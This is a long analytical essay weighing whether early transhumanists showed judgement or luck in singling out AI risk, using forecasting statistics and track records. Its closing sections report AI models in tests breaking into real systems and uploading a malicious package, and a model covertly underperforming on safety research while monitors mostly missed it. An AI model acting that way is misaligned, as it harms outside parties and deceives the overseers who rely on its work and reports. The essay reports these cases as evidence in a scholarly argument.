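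Suppose a group has ten independent worries, each with a 10% chance of coming true. The chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

If a group with no insight had ten independent worries, each with a 10% chance of coming true, it would have about a two-in-three chance of being right at least once. That figure depends heavily on the assumptions. It rises to 88% with twenty such worries and falls to 18% with ten worries that each have a 2% chance.

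Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, used a formal model to show that correctly predicting an extreme event may indicate poor forecasting ability. Results from two laboratory experiments and the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters were consistent with the model. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that extreme outcomes are rare, so people who use all the available information seldom predict them, while people who overreact to a hint often predict them. Fang applies this to people who foresee a disruptive technology as well as to those who predict a stock market crash.

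In a made-up example, two of 100 new technologies will change the world. A careful forecaster has a 10% chance of flagging each of those two and a 1% chance of flagging each of the others. A rash forecaster has a 30% chance of flagging each of the 100. The rash forecaster is three times as likely to have named any particular winner, but also raises about 29 false alarms, compared with the careful forecaster's one. Anybody who looks only at the winner will wrongly conclude that the rash forecaster is better.

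Still, careful forecasters have done badly on AI in particular. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a tournament that included superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions. They gave AI a 9.3% chance of reaching the score it later reached on a mathematics test, 7.2% on a general knowledge test and 20.1% on a reading test. Specialists gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. So an unusually bold forecast about AI isn't, by itself, much reason to distrust the forecaster.

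### Garfinkel's examples

Most of the evidence for the view that AI was a lucky pick comes from Yudkowsky's old predictions. Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* collects six examples of what he saw as overconfidence by Yudkowsky. By 2022 Yudkowsky was saying that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel worried that newcomers were taking Yudkowsky's word for it.

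Garfinkel's first example is Yudkowsky's forecast that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and, by default, cause human extinction. Yudkowsky had based the date on recent laboratory news. Machines could already make any DNA sequence, and microscope probes had begun to form chemical bonds. He thought 100 kilobytes of information from the future could specify a protein to build a device that would give people nanotechnology overnight. He also considered deliberate misuse virtually certain.

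In about 2000, the Singularity Institute guessed that its own final-stage AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. It also sponsored Flare, a programming language that, according to its documentation, would solve problems no other language realistically could. Garfinkel had the impression that none of this work had proved clearly useful for developing AI.

He thought the nanotechnology forecast mattered because it was so similar to the later one about AI. In both cases, Yudkowsky had thought about an emerging technology for a long time and was far more confident than most people that it would soon kill everyone. If the same habits of mind produced both forecasts, the failure of the first should make people trust the second less.

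This is a fair reason to doubt his confidence, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI is dangerous. The nanotechnology forecast failed because chemists didn't build an assembler. The AI forecast depends much more on whether people can control a very capable AI, and a bad record on dates has little bearing on that.

Garfinkel also cited Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement writing an AI that soon rewrote itself and rapidly became far more capable. When Hanson asked about economic growth of twenty orders of magnitude in a week, Yudkowsky said growth that fast might occur only in the last stage, after the AI had nanotechnology. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data, which have since proved central. But he had also praised Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense facts that Garfinkel now considers a dead end. Garfinkel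 called the debate a more disputable example than his first two, and many of Yudkowsky's defenders still expect a sudden jump in AI capability.

Garfinkel acknowledged that he had picked the examples to make a point, and that a full survey would surely make Yudkowsky's record look better. He thought the selection was fair because Yudkowsky already commanded great respect and often drew attention to his own successes. Garfinkel estimated the risk from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-middle single-digit percentage, and he thought it might still deserve more attention than any other existential risk. His essay therefore argues against adopting Yudkowsky's probabilities, and people who use it to show that choosing AI was luck go further than he did.

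### Disowning a forecast

The essay drew long replies. One defender said it was like judging an adult by their high-school essays, since Yudkowsky was about 20 when he last revised the nanotechnology forecast and perhaps 17 when he first wrote it. On his website, Yudkowsky tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name. The defender also pointed out that the institute had called its dates for AI "only a guess", and argued that Yudkowsky and Hanson had both done far better than most technological forecasters by recognising so early that AI would matter.

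Yudkowsky's age at the time is a good reason to give his old forecasts less weight. That he later disowned them is a much weaker reason, because a forecaster who could erase each miss by disowning it would always have a perfect record. He also took the view he disowned seriously enough that it was one of his main reasons for co-founding an institute. If defenders discard everything before 2002, they can credit him for the better arguments he made later, but not for choosing AI in 2000.

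Yudkowsky's AI forecast would count for more if he had learned from his mistake about nanotechnology. Garfinkel couldn't find anywhere that Yudkowsky had explained what that mistake taught him about forecasting AI. In response, the defender quoted a passage from *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, which Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021. Most of the essay is an imaginary conversation with people who use the computing power of brains to estimate when AI will arrive. In the passage, Luke Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, brings up a "certain teenaged futurist" who had made predictions of his own. Yudkowsky then has a pompous critic mock the predictions he himself made in March 1999, which were a seed AI in 2020 and nanowar before 2015.

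Yudkowsky answers that almost nobody was putting probability distributions on such forecasts in 1999, so it is unreasonable to hold a 19-year-old to later standards. He says his younger self still had a promising future, partly because he was willing to be plainly wrong and to notice it. He also declines to argue that because he couldn't forecast AI, nobody else can. But elsewhere in the essay he calls his younger self "a minor public intellectual on the topic" and admits that people were already inviting him to online discussions of the Singularity and mentioning him in printed books.

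The point about probability distributions is not very convincing, because Yudkowsky gave one himself three months after the message he quotes. In *Interesting Pieces of the Future* (1999), he put a 95% probability on life as we know it ending between 2005 and 2040, and a two-thirds probability on it ending between 2010 and 2025. The narrower range has passed, but this is only mildly embarrassing, since a good forecaster should miss a two-thirds range one time in three and the wider range has not ended.

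Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, defended Yudkowsky by arguing that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that people with cleaner records have mostly avoided making big claims. He thought knowing which ideas to take seriously was more useful than having exact probabilities. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was an unusually original thinker, but said this didn't mean people should give unusual weight to his probabilities.

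Someone could be right to focus on AI and still be badly wrong about how much other work to give up for it. Another participant pointed out that if AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing extinction from an engineered pandemic helps in only one possible future in 10,000. If the risk from AI is below 50%, it helps in more than half of them, which makes the same work more than 5,000 times as valuable.

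### Remembering the hits

In 2025 a satirist revived the old plan to rush Friendly AI in order to stop gray goo. The argument starts from an estimate that the future could hold 10⁵² lives. Even if money spent on AI has only one chance in 10⁴⁰ of saving them, the expected benefit is

$$10^{52} \times 10^{-40} = 10^{12}$$

or a trillion lives. At $3,000 to save a life, funders should be willing to spend $3 quadrillion. The satirist then claims at least one chance in 10⁴⁸ of building Friendly AI within twenty years and offers to do it for $1 million a year.

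The joke is mostly about multiplying invented probabilities by enormous stakes, but some of the discussion below it was about track records. One reader, who thinks the dangers of AI deserve attention, wrote that it would be impressive if a community formally recorded its predictions and they usually came true. Informal records are less persuasive because people may remember the striking successes and forget the failures. The satirist, no longer joking, compared this to friends and relatives who pick their own shares and check their results against the market only when they are ahead, even though shares have a price every day. Predictions about AI are much vaguer, so it is even easier to remember them as more accurate than they were.

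Critics can also remember selectively. The satire repeats the claim that Yudkowsky forecast a 70% chance of extinction from nanotechnology, but his 1999 message gave a 30% chance of surviving all dangers, including AI.

### What one hit in two is worth

A fair test has to count the misses as well. Take the two dangers this circle feared most, nanotechnology and AI, and say for now that AI was a hit and nanotechnology a miss. Suppose a skilled group is right about half of its top picks and an unskilled one about a tenth. The chance of exactly one hit in two is then

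$$2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.50 \qquad \text{against} \qquad 2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$$

The skilled group is about 2.8 times as likely to produce this record. Given this likelihood ratio, someone who began with even odds that the group was skilled should end up at about 74%, and someone who began at 20% should end up at 41%. This is modest evidence of skill, and a sceptic could accept it and still think the group probably wasn't skilled.

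The ratio changes with the assumed rates:

| Skilled group's hit rate | Unskilled group's hit rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 10% | 2.8 |
| 50% | 5% | 5.3 |
| 50% | 2% | 12.8 |
| 20% | 2% | 8.2 |
| 80% | 10% | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10% | 1.0 |

In the last row, a group that is right 90% of the time has an 18% chance of exactly one hit in two, the same as a group that is right 10% of the time, so the miss cancels out the hit. The other rows depend most on the rate assumed for unskilled groups. Ten percent seems generous for guesswork, because very few of the technologies that people speculated about in 2000 have become as important as AI. With a rate of 2%, one hit in two is fairly strong evidence of skill, even if skilled groups are right only 20% of the time.

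But all of this assumes two picks. If the group made *n* picks and had one hit, the original rates of 50% and 10% give

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = 5 \times \left(\frac{5}{9}\right)^{n-1}$$

The ratio is 1.5 with three picks but about 0.86 with four, so one success in four is slight evidence against skill. With ten picks, the ratio is about 0.025. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how long the list actually was.

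### Counting the worries

In January 1999, Yudkowsky named three major technologies and expected one of them, collaborative filtering, to be the next thing as big as the computer. He also thought there was a substantial chance that the fight over neurohacking would lead technical people to secede from the United States, or lead mobs to destroy major scientific centres.

His list that June was longer. He called the items possibilities and "not necessarily predictions", so it would be unfair to mark them as firm forecasts, but they give a good idea of how widely he was speculating:

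| Possibility in June 1999 | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering destroys the marketing industry | Recommendation software spread, but marketers use it too |
| Neurohackers rewire their brains and governments try to ban it | No |
| Self-improving code merges all corporate software into one system | No |
| Programs improve in kind with more computing power, and demand for hardware surges | Largely yes, by a different method |
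| Software agents do most of the world's buying | No |
| Computer-assisted barter replaces money | No |
| An assembler leads to a war that destroys the planet's crust | No |
| Small AIs spread through business software, and a huge open-source project tries to build a human-level one | Partly |
| That AI redesigns itself and masters nanotechnology in under a day | No |
| The Singularity | No |

A strict grader would count one in ten of his predictions as correct, and a generous one might count three. The correct predictions are all about software, the subject he knew best, but so are several of the wrong ones.

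Bostrom's 2002 paper gives the fullest list of dangers. Besides the eleven sudden extinctions, it lists five ways for progress to stop for good, four bad futures with advanced technology, and three slow declines. Four of the 23 entries are just "something unforeseen". The other 19 include conquest by aliens, falling intelligence through natural selection, and takeover by an uploaded person. The shutdown of a simulation we live in is listed just above badly programmed superintelligence.

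Bostrom left out supernovae, supervolcanoes, a gradual loss of human fertility and other dangers because he thought they were too unlikely to cause a sudden extinction. But AI's place in the top four of his ranking is poor evidence that he had singled it out, because a random ordering of eleven dangers would put it there 36% of the time.

None of the 19 dangers, including AI, was a hit if a hit means that the catastrophe happened. The case for good judgement needs a looser standard, such as counting any danger that later became serious enough to worry many experts. Nuclear war, disease and global warming easily meet that standard, but many other people already feared them, so they are weak evidence of this group's judgement in particular.

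That leaves about six dangers, counting repeated entries once, that few people outside the group took seriously in 2002: nanotechnology, superintelligence, takeover by an uploaded person, simulation shutdown, hostile aliens, and the gradual erosion of human values by evolution. Only superintelligence has become a widespread concern among experts. One hit in six would count against the group, at about one to four. But nobody could expect to see signs of a simulation shutdown by 2026, and Bostrom placed the aliens and the erosion of values in a more distant future. It makes little sense to count those three as misses, and excluding them leaves one hit in three.

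Effort is probably a better guide than mentions to what early transhumanists picked. People founded organisations to deal with nanotechnology and AI, but nobody founded one to prevent simulation shutdown. By that measure there were two main picks, or three if Yudkowsky's early enthusiasm for neurohacking counts. The sceptic's list of ten is therefore too long, and the resulting ratio of 1.5 to 2.8 slightly favours skill over luck.

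### Two linked bets

This calculation still treats nanotechnology and AI as separate bets, but Yudkowsky thought either one could lead to the other. In January 1999, he wrote that people should attempt a Singularity as soon as nanotechnology could supply the hardware for a seed AI. In June, he described a scenario in which the AI mastered nanotechnology within a day.

The sceptic's opening calculation is weaker when worries are linked. If ten worries each have a 10% chance of coming true, the chance that at least one does is 65% if they are independent, but only 10% if they all come true together or not at all. Real worries fall somewhere between these two cases. Many of Bostrom's entries, for example, depend on technology continuing to advance quickly.

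The link makes less difference to the likelihood ratio. If *p* is the hit rate and *ρ* is the correlation between two picks, the chance of exactly one hit is

$$2p(1-p)(1-\rho)$$

If the correlation is the same for both groups, the last factor cancels and the ratio stays at 2.8. But a strong correlation makes a single hit surprising for everybody. AI has advanced enormously and nobody has built an assembler, which fits badly with the idea that each would quickly lead to the other. Yudkowsky can reply that he meant a superintelligence, which nobody has built yet.

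Suppose an advanced AI does arrive and then builds assemblers. On the original numbers, two independent successes would favour skill over luck by 25 to 1. If the second success followed almost automatically from the first, however, it would add very little evidence, and the ratio would be closer to 5 to 1.

### Who is left to tell the story

If twenty small groups in 2000 each had a different strange fear and a 10% chance of being right, two would be right on average. Those two would attract money, recruits and journalists, while the other eighteen would close their websites. Someone who heard only about the successful groups would learn almost nothing from their success about whether they were skilled or lucky, because they would never hear about a group that failed. When selection is this complete, the likelihood ratio for skill over luck is about 1, however impressive the original prediction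 was.

Something like this selection happened within the transhumanist circle. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology faded and left few successors to explain why its worry had been reasonable. The organisations that worked on AI grew, and their members now write most of the essays and memoirs. The selection was incomplete, because many of the failed predictions are still online in the mailing-list archive and in the old essays and institute documents that Garfinkel quoted.

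The people who chose AI also helped make their prediction come true. They introduced donors to DeepMind's founders and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. AI companies would probably have appeared anyway, but these people deserve less credit for predicting an outcome they helped bring about.

Another kind of selection can make the forecasters' record look worse than it should. If a prediction of extinction comes true, nobody is left to record it, so all such predictions on record have failed or are still pending. Bostrom similarly warned in 2002 against taking humanity's survival so far as evidence that it is hard to destroy. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, likewise note that nobody will ever know how lucky people have been to avoid a third world war. This selection might partly excuse Yudkowsky's failed forecast of nanowar, but not his forecast that somebody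 would build an assembler by 2010, because nobody came close.

### Is a long list good policy?

Defenders can accept that most of the worries came to nothing and still say the list was sensible. If a disaster would cost a hundred times as much as preventing it, prevention is worthwhile whenever the disaster's probability is above 1%. Even perfectly judged warnings at that threshold will be wrong 99 times out of 100. By this rule, ten worries at 10% each would all deserve attention, even though about nine of them would probably come to nothing.

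Scott Alexander's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* makes a similar point about repeated warnings. In its example, a patient wants to take 100 milligrams of an experimental drug. The doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether it is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The doctor then warns against a higher dose. Each warning can look foolish afterwards, but the doctor is right to keep giving them because a higher dose may still be dangerous.

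This is a good defence of someone who says a danger is unlikely but worth preparing for. It suits Bostrom, who offered his ranking as a basis for discussion, but not the Yudkowsky of 1999, who thought humanity would probably not survive. He was making a forecast, so it is fair to judge it as one.

There is also a price for listing everything. Tetlock and colleagues were answering the risk analyst Nassim Taleb and his co-authors, who put more weight on warning of disasters that could spread through a whole system, even at the cost of many false alarms. They illustrate the trade-off with rough curves based on a forecasting tournament:

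| Share of real dangers caught | False alarm rate, superforecasters | False alarm rate, regular forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

The tournament asked about events with a likelihood between 10% and 90%, and nobody knows how well the same skills carry over to rare catastrophes. But in general, forecasters who catch more of the real dangers also raise more false alarms. A superforecaster who catches half the real dangers raises an alarm about three times as often for a real danger as for a false one. For one who catches 99%, the ratio is only 1.1, so an alarm provides almost no information. A very broad list therefore helps avoid overlooking a danger, but its compilers can't claim much credit when one entry proves important.

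Nobody can prepare fully for every threat, either. Tetlock and colleagues argue that unless there is some way to discard implausible threats, anyone with a frightening enough story could block any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. The satirist's demand for $3 quadrillion has the same problem. Anyone setting priorities has to judge how likely each threat is, even if nobody writes those judgements down.

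By the mid-2010s, the people who moved from nanotechnology to AI were spending most of their money on AI, one of Bostrom's 19 dangers, so they can't defend their choice by saying that it is prudent to worry about many things. Critics can't explain the choice by the length of the list alone, because a long list makes it likely that some entry will turn out to be a good pick but doesn't help anyone decide which one to back.

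## What would tell judgement from luck

Other evidence can help show whether choosing AI took judgement, which the length of the old lists can't settle. If early transhumanists chose AI because of good arguments, they should have settled on it before the field gave everyone a reason to worry. They should also have done better than others who wrote about the future in the same years, and they shouldn't have mostly caused AI's arrival themselves. Finally, their warning deserves credit only if AI is dangerous in roughly the way they described, not merely if it became important.

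### Did the fear come before the evidence?

The most convenient dividing line is the autumn of 2012, when a neural network built by Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students in Toronto won the main image-recognition contest. It made about 15% errors, against 26% for the runner-up. Anyone who already put AI above nanotechnology can't have been reacting to that result. (The line isn't perfectly clean. IBM's Watson had beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, though a quiz machine gave people little reason to fear for humanity.)

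Yudkowsky passes this test easily, since he had published his main arguments about AI by 2008. *Other Existential Risks*, a LessWrong post from 2010, attributes to the Singularity Institute the view that an organisation with its resources could best prevent a global catastrophe by promoting research on friendly AI, opposing unsafe AI and encouraging rational thought. Someone could accept this claim about where extra effort would do the most good and still think that nanotechnology was more likely to kill people first.

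Bostrom is a less clear case. In the early 2010s he still listed advanced biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence as sources of existential risk, and his book about AI alone came out in 2014.

The people at the 2008 Oxford conference rated nanotechnology weapons and AI equally likely to cause extinction, and they didn't single out AI for action either. When Sandberg and Bostrom invited them to make recommendations to policymakers, several argued for nuclear disarmament, and many wanted better defences against the misuse of biotechnology. They disagreed about nanotechnology and AI. Some would have avoided funding such technologies, while others wanted crash programmes to make sure the technologies ended up in the right hands.

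The best evidence about the wider community comes from LessWrong's surveys of its readers, who picked the catastrophe they feared most from a list. *2011 Survey Results* covers 1,090 people and *2014 Survey Results* covers 1,503. The table also includes the survey from late 2012:

| Most feared catastrophe | 2011 | 2012 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 17.8% | 23% | 20.6% |
| Unfriendly AI | 16.5% | 13.5% | 16.2% |
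| Nuclear war | 13.9% | 13.1% | 15.8% |
| Nanotechnology | 4.2% | 4.1% | 3.1% |

By December 2011, about four times as many readers feared AI most as feared nanotechnology most. AI's share was no higher in 2014 than in 2011, so deep learning's early successes made no visible difference. The fall in nanotechnology's share is small enough to be due to chance. The question covered any disaster that would kill most of humanity, so a reader could choose a pandemic and still think AI was more likely to kill everyone.

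The respondents were readers of a site that Yudkowsky had founded, so they may have been repeating his views. One reader who analysed the 2011 answers found that people with stronger ties to the community were more likely to choose AI. He or she measured those ties by people's standing on the site, how long they had been there and how much of Yudkowsky's series of essays they had read. Perhaps the essays persuaded them, or perhaps people who disagreed left. But most of those who had read at least three quarters of the essays did not follow him in choosing AI. There were about 420 of them, and only 180 respondents in the whole survey chose AI. Even if all 180 were in this group, 57% of the group picked something else or skipped the question.

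This community's median guess for when the Singularity would happen was 2067 in 2009, 2080 in 2011 and 2090 in 2014. The forecast got later while neural networks were starting to beat every other method at recognising images and speech. By 2023, after chatbots had become famous, the median was 2040. These readers were worried about AI well before the evidence arrived, but like most other people, they changed their minds about its timing only afterwards.

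It is harder to say what made them less afraid of nanotechnology. Moriarty's group had trouble with diamond in 2008 and 2009, but few people outside the field would have heard about it, and no public failure occurred that could have changed thousands of minds. The tie in 2008 and the four-to-one ratio in 2011 don't show that opinion changed over those three years, because conference participants and website readers are different groups and were answering different questions. In May 2014, a futurist answering the public's questions about extinction still mentioned nanotechnology beside AI as a more distant danger, and meant arms races and targeted poisons, not gray goo.

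Overall, the leaders of the Singularity Institute chose AI because of arguments, and most of the money and staff came after the field had started to produce striking results. This is good evidence that the leaders weren't following a fashion, but much weaker evidence that they weren't lucky, because anyone who picked AI early and stuck with it would pass the same test. Chris Phoenix committed to molecular manufacturing just as early and as firmly, and he would have passed too if the chemistry had gone better.

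### Two other lists of dangers

Two well-known books from the same period offer a comparison, because their authors didn't belong to the transhumanist circle. The astronomer Martin Rees published *Our Final Century* in 2003, and Richard Posner, a judge on a US appeals court, published *Catastrophe* in 2004. Both discussed nanotechnology and superintelligent machines. By 2004, therefore, having AI on a list of dangers was nothing special. (Both men wrote after Joy's essay had brought these fears to a wide readership, so they probably owed something to the transhumanists.)

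Rees and Posner emphasised different dangers. Rees gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century and was especially worried about biology. He bet $1,000 that by 2020 a biological attack or accident would kill a million people. Covid killed many more, but it counts only if the virus escaped from a laboratory, which people still dispute. Posner worked out the costs and benefits of guarding against four dangers in particular: asteroids, a particle accelerator accident, global warming and bioterrorism.

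Rees's choice also looks good today, but governments had feared germ weapons for decades, so it was a safer choice than AI and being right about it is less impressive. If the aim was to find a danger that most experts were ignoring and would later have to take seriously, the people who concentrated on AI did better than Rees or Posner. This compares only three lists, though, so the difference could easily be chance. Rees seems to have thought the transhumanists' subject worth pursuing, since he co-founded the Cambridge centre on existential risk with Tallinn in 2012.

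### How often futurists are right

Larger samples exist for a slightly different question: how often people who make many predictions about technology turn out to be right. The most useful is a study that Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, commissioned from the consultancy Arb Research. Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he wanted forecasters who weren't famous for having been right. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction. Beforehand he searched only briefly for their predictions, and found a few good and bad examples but nothing systematic.

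Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and ignored their stories. Its researchers pulled out every prediction they could find, and worked with contractors to grade each one as right, wrong or ambiguous. They also rated how far it departed from what people believed at the time. Most predictions had no date, so they usually filled in the author's average time horizon. The results below are for predictions at least 30 years ahead. The third column is a harsher score that counts every ambiguous case as a miss, and the last covers only the predictions that the graders considered difficult:

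| Writer | Right, leaving out ambiguous cases | Right, counting them as misses | Difficult predictions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 35% | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 40% | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 28% | 1 of 17 (6%) |

Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would read documents on their telephone screens and that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars. He also expected cars to float a foot or two above the road. In 1949 Clarke expected robot explorers "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983.

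Karnofsky called the overall record fine, and thought that current forecasts about AI, which involve much more work, should do better. He had a stake in this conclusion because he was arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history. He also cited an assessment that about 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, were accurate. One of his colleagues thought the book had presented its forecasts with 90–95% confidence. If so, Kahn and Wiener made the same mistake as the young Yudkowsky, who had some good ideas but was far too sure of them.

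In 2022, a stricter grader assessed the futurists listed on Wikipedia, taking their words literally and counting near misses as misses. None of those he could score did better than 10%. He also objected that some of the predictions Arb had marked right were questions, or remarks too vague to be proved wrong. The gap between 10% and 45% therefore comes largely from the grading methods, so scores from the two are not comparable.

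Kurzweil is the only transhumanist both cover. Volunteers who graded his 1999 predictions found about as many true as false for 2009, but almost three times as many false as true for 2019. The stricter critic pointed out that adding up all the votes is misleading because the volunteers chose which predictions to skip. When he averaged the votes for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 for 2019 came out plainly true, and 32 plainly false. When he graded another list himself, he judged Kurzweil right on 4 of 59.

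Yudkowsky's ten possibilities from June 1999 contain one hit on a strict reading and three on a generous one. The three science-fiction writers together were right 44% of the time. If ten independent predictions each had a 44% chance, the chance of getting one or none right would be about 3%, and the chance of getting three or fewer right about 29%. So on the strict reading he did worse than they did, and on the generous reading nobody could tell. (The comparison is rough, because his ten possibilities were linked and many of Clarke's predictions were cautious remarks about rockets.)

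There is no sign that the transhumanists were unusually good at predicting technology in detail, which counts against the idea that they were unusually good at forecasting in general. They could still have been good at judging which possibility mattered most, which none of these studies measured.

The stricter grader thought the better forecasters knew their subjects in depth and reviewed their mistakes, while the worse ones applied one or two big ideas to everything. Yudkowsky's two main forecasts fit that pattern fairly well. He wrote about chemistry as an outsider and extrapolated from encouraging news. AI was his own subject, and there he at least found several arguments that still held after people completely changed how they built AI systems.

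The sceptical experts are harder to score than the futurists. The AI researchers who met at Asilomar in 2009 doubted that anyone would lose control of AI on a large scale, but they gave no probability. Enrico Fermi was similarly vague in 1939, when he called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility". When a colleague asked what he meant, he said about 10%, and less than four years later he was running the first reactor. If the panel members privately meant 10%, they disagreed with Yudkowsky and Bostrom less than it seemed, though they drew very different conclusions about what to do.

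### Did they make their own prediction come true?

People who feared AI helped DeepMind find investors, influenced the decision to start OpenAI and funded Anthropic's first round. If they caused AI to arrive, its arrival is weaker evidence of their foresight.

The size of this effect depends on one number. Let *s* be the chance that a skilled group's chosen worry comes true without any help from the group, and *u* the same chance for an unskilled group. Let *c* be the chance that the group's own efforts bring it about when it wouldn't otherwise have happened. A success then favours skill over luck by a ratio of

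$$\frac{s + (1-s)\,c}{u + (1-u)\,c}$$

If *s* is 50% and *u* is 10%, as before, the ratio is 5 when the group had no influence. It falls to 2.9 if *c* is 10%, and to 1.8 if *c* is 30%. Including the failed bet on nanotechnology lowers these last two figures to 1.6 and about 1. So if the transhumanists had a 30% chance of creating advanced AI in a world that would otherwise not have had it, their record would be no evidence of skill.

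For AI at some point this century, *c* is probably far below 30%. Hinton's group developed its 2012 network at a university, using graphics chips designed for computer games. In 2017, researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. None of this relied on money from people who feared AI. Once it was clear that larger networks worked better, any of several rich companies could have paid to build them.

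The effect on the date is probably larger. DeepMind and OpenAI both pursued general AI when most companies wanted narrower products, and OpenAI's chatbot set off a race that nearly every other company joined. Without them, today's systems might have arrived several years later. Other developers are now close behind. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimates that the best downloadable model, which is Chinese, trails the best public closed models by about three months. This is only weak evidence that the leaders hardly mattered, because developers who can study a leader's products will catch up much faster than they would have made the same discoveries alone.

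Nanotechnology provides a rough control. Many of the same people wanted to build it and had rich backers too, but nobody produced an assembler. Enthusiasts evidently can't bring a technology into existence just by believing in it, so AI's success must have owed a lot to the technology itself. (They also spent far less on nanotechnology, so the control is a poor one.)

A reasonable guess for *c* is 5–10% for AI arriving this century, which would leave a ratio of about 3 to 3.6 before counting the failed prediction about nanotechnology. The ratio would be higher for AI arriving by 2026. The correction reduces the credit these people deserve for predicting AI, but they still deserve most of it.

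It has less effect on the warning about AI's goals, because funding a laboratory doesn't make its systems behave badly. But many of the people who test AI systems for dangerous behaviour come from the community that predicted it. They look harder for such behaviour than others would, and they choose what to call it. The best evidence therefore comes from cases where something went wrong outside a test.

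### Which parts of the warning have come true?

Early writers on AI made several separate claims, and these have fared differently:

| Part of the warning | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| General AI will match experts at much of their work | Right |
| It will probably arrive between 2005 and 2020 | Too early |
| AI will speed up its own development | Right, but gradually so far |
| A small team's program will leap ahead within weeks | Has not happened |
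| Great ability will not guarantee good goals | Largely right |
| People will struggle to notice when the goals are wrong | Partly right |
| AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity | Has not happened |

There is little left to argue about in AI's ability. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026) reported that nine outside mathematicians had checked the proof. Similar systems write software, search it for weaknesses and do a growing share of the research at the companies that make them.

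That last use bears on the old idea of an AI that improves itself. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This is the feedback Yudkowsky described, though it is happening at a large company with enormous computers and over months instead of days, and it could still accelerate.

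### Do the AIs have good goals?

In the summer of 2026, Claude models that Anthropic was testing for hacking skills broke into real computer systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) described four such cases. In one, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

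Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their task recklessly, and it called this behaviour misaligned. A sceptic can fairly say that the testers caused the attacks, since a human who had been told that the targets were fake might have attacked them too. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. The models were trying to finish the job they had been given, not to rebel or gain power for themselves, but they gave too little weight to everything else. This is a mild version of what goes wrong in Bostrom's paperclip story.

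*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched programming tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as research on making AI more capable. The drop was associated with ethical doubts, for instance about teaching other models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thought that an open refusal would often have been right. An earlier model had shown almost no such gap, so the more capable model was less reliable in this respect.

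Yudkowsky predicted that training might give an AI motives its makers hadn't intended, and that they might not find out from its ordinary behaviour, though nobody in 2000 predicted an AI that would quietly neglect safety research on moral grounds. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed what the model was doing, and its researchers did not find the exact cause. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) found that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which removes one of the best ways to check on them.

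Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI found that its next models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces, although in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. In August, AI agents at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failings in small models, including deception and flattery, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. More than a billion people use AI, mostly without serious harm. This would be surprising if almost any mistake in an AI's goals were fatal, as some early writers suggested. Those writers can answer that they meant an AI too powerful for anyone to correct, which today's systems are not.

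The evidence supports the claim that making an AI more capable doesn't reliably give it the goals its makers want, but it doesn't yet support the stronger claim that such an AI will try to take control. Someone who thought in 2009 that AI researchers would deal with these problems as they arose has been wrong about some of them but could still be right about the most important ones.

### What experts think of the remaining danger

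AI researchers now take the possibility of catastrophe much more seriously than the Asilomar panel did. AI Impacts, a research group, asks them about it in large surveys. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, each respondent was randomly given one of three similar questions about existential risk, in case the wording affected the answers. In 2023 the median answer to every version was 5% or 10%. The median answer at the Oxford conference in 2008 was 5%. The wording differs and the Oxford participants were considering only this century, but the typical AI researcher seems to have arrived at about the same number 15 years later. That is probably the best evidence that the conference's fear of AI was not just eccentric.

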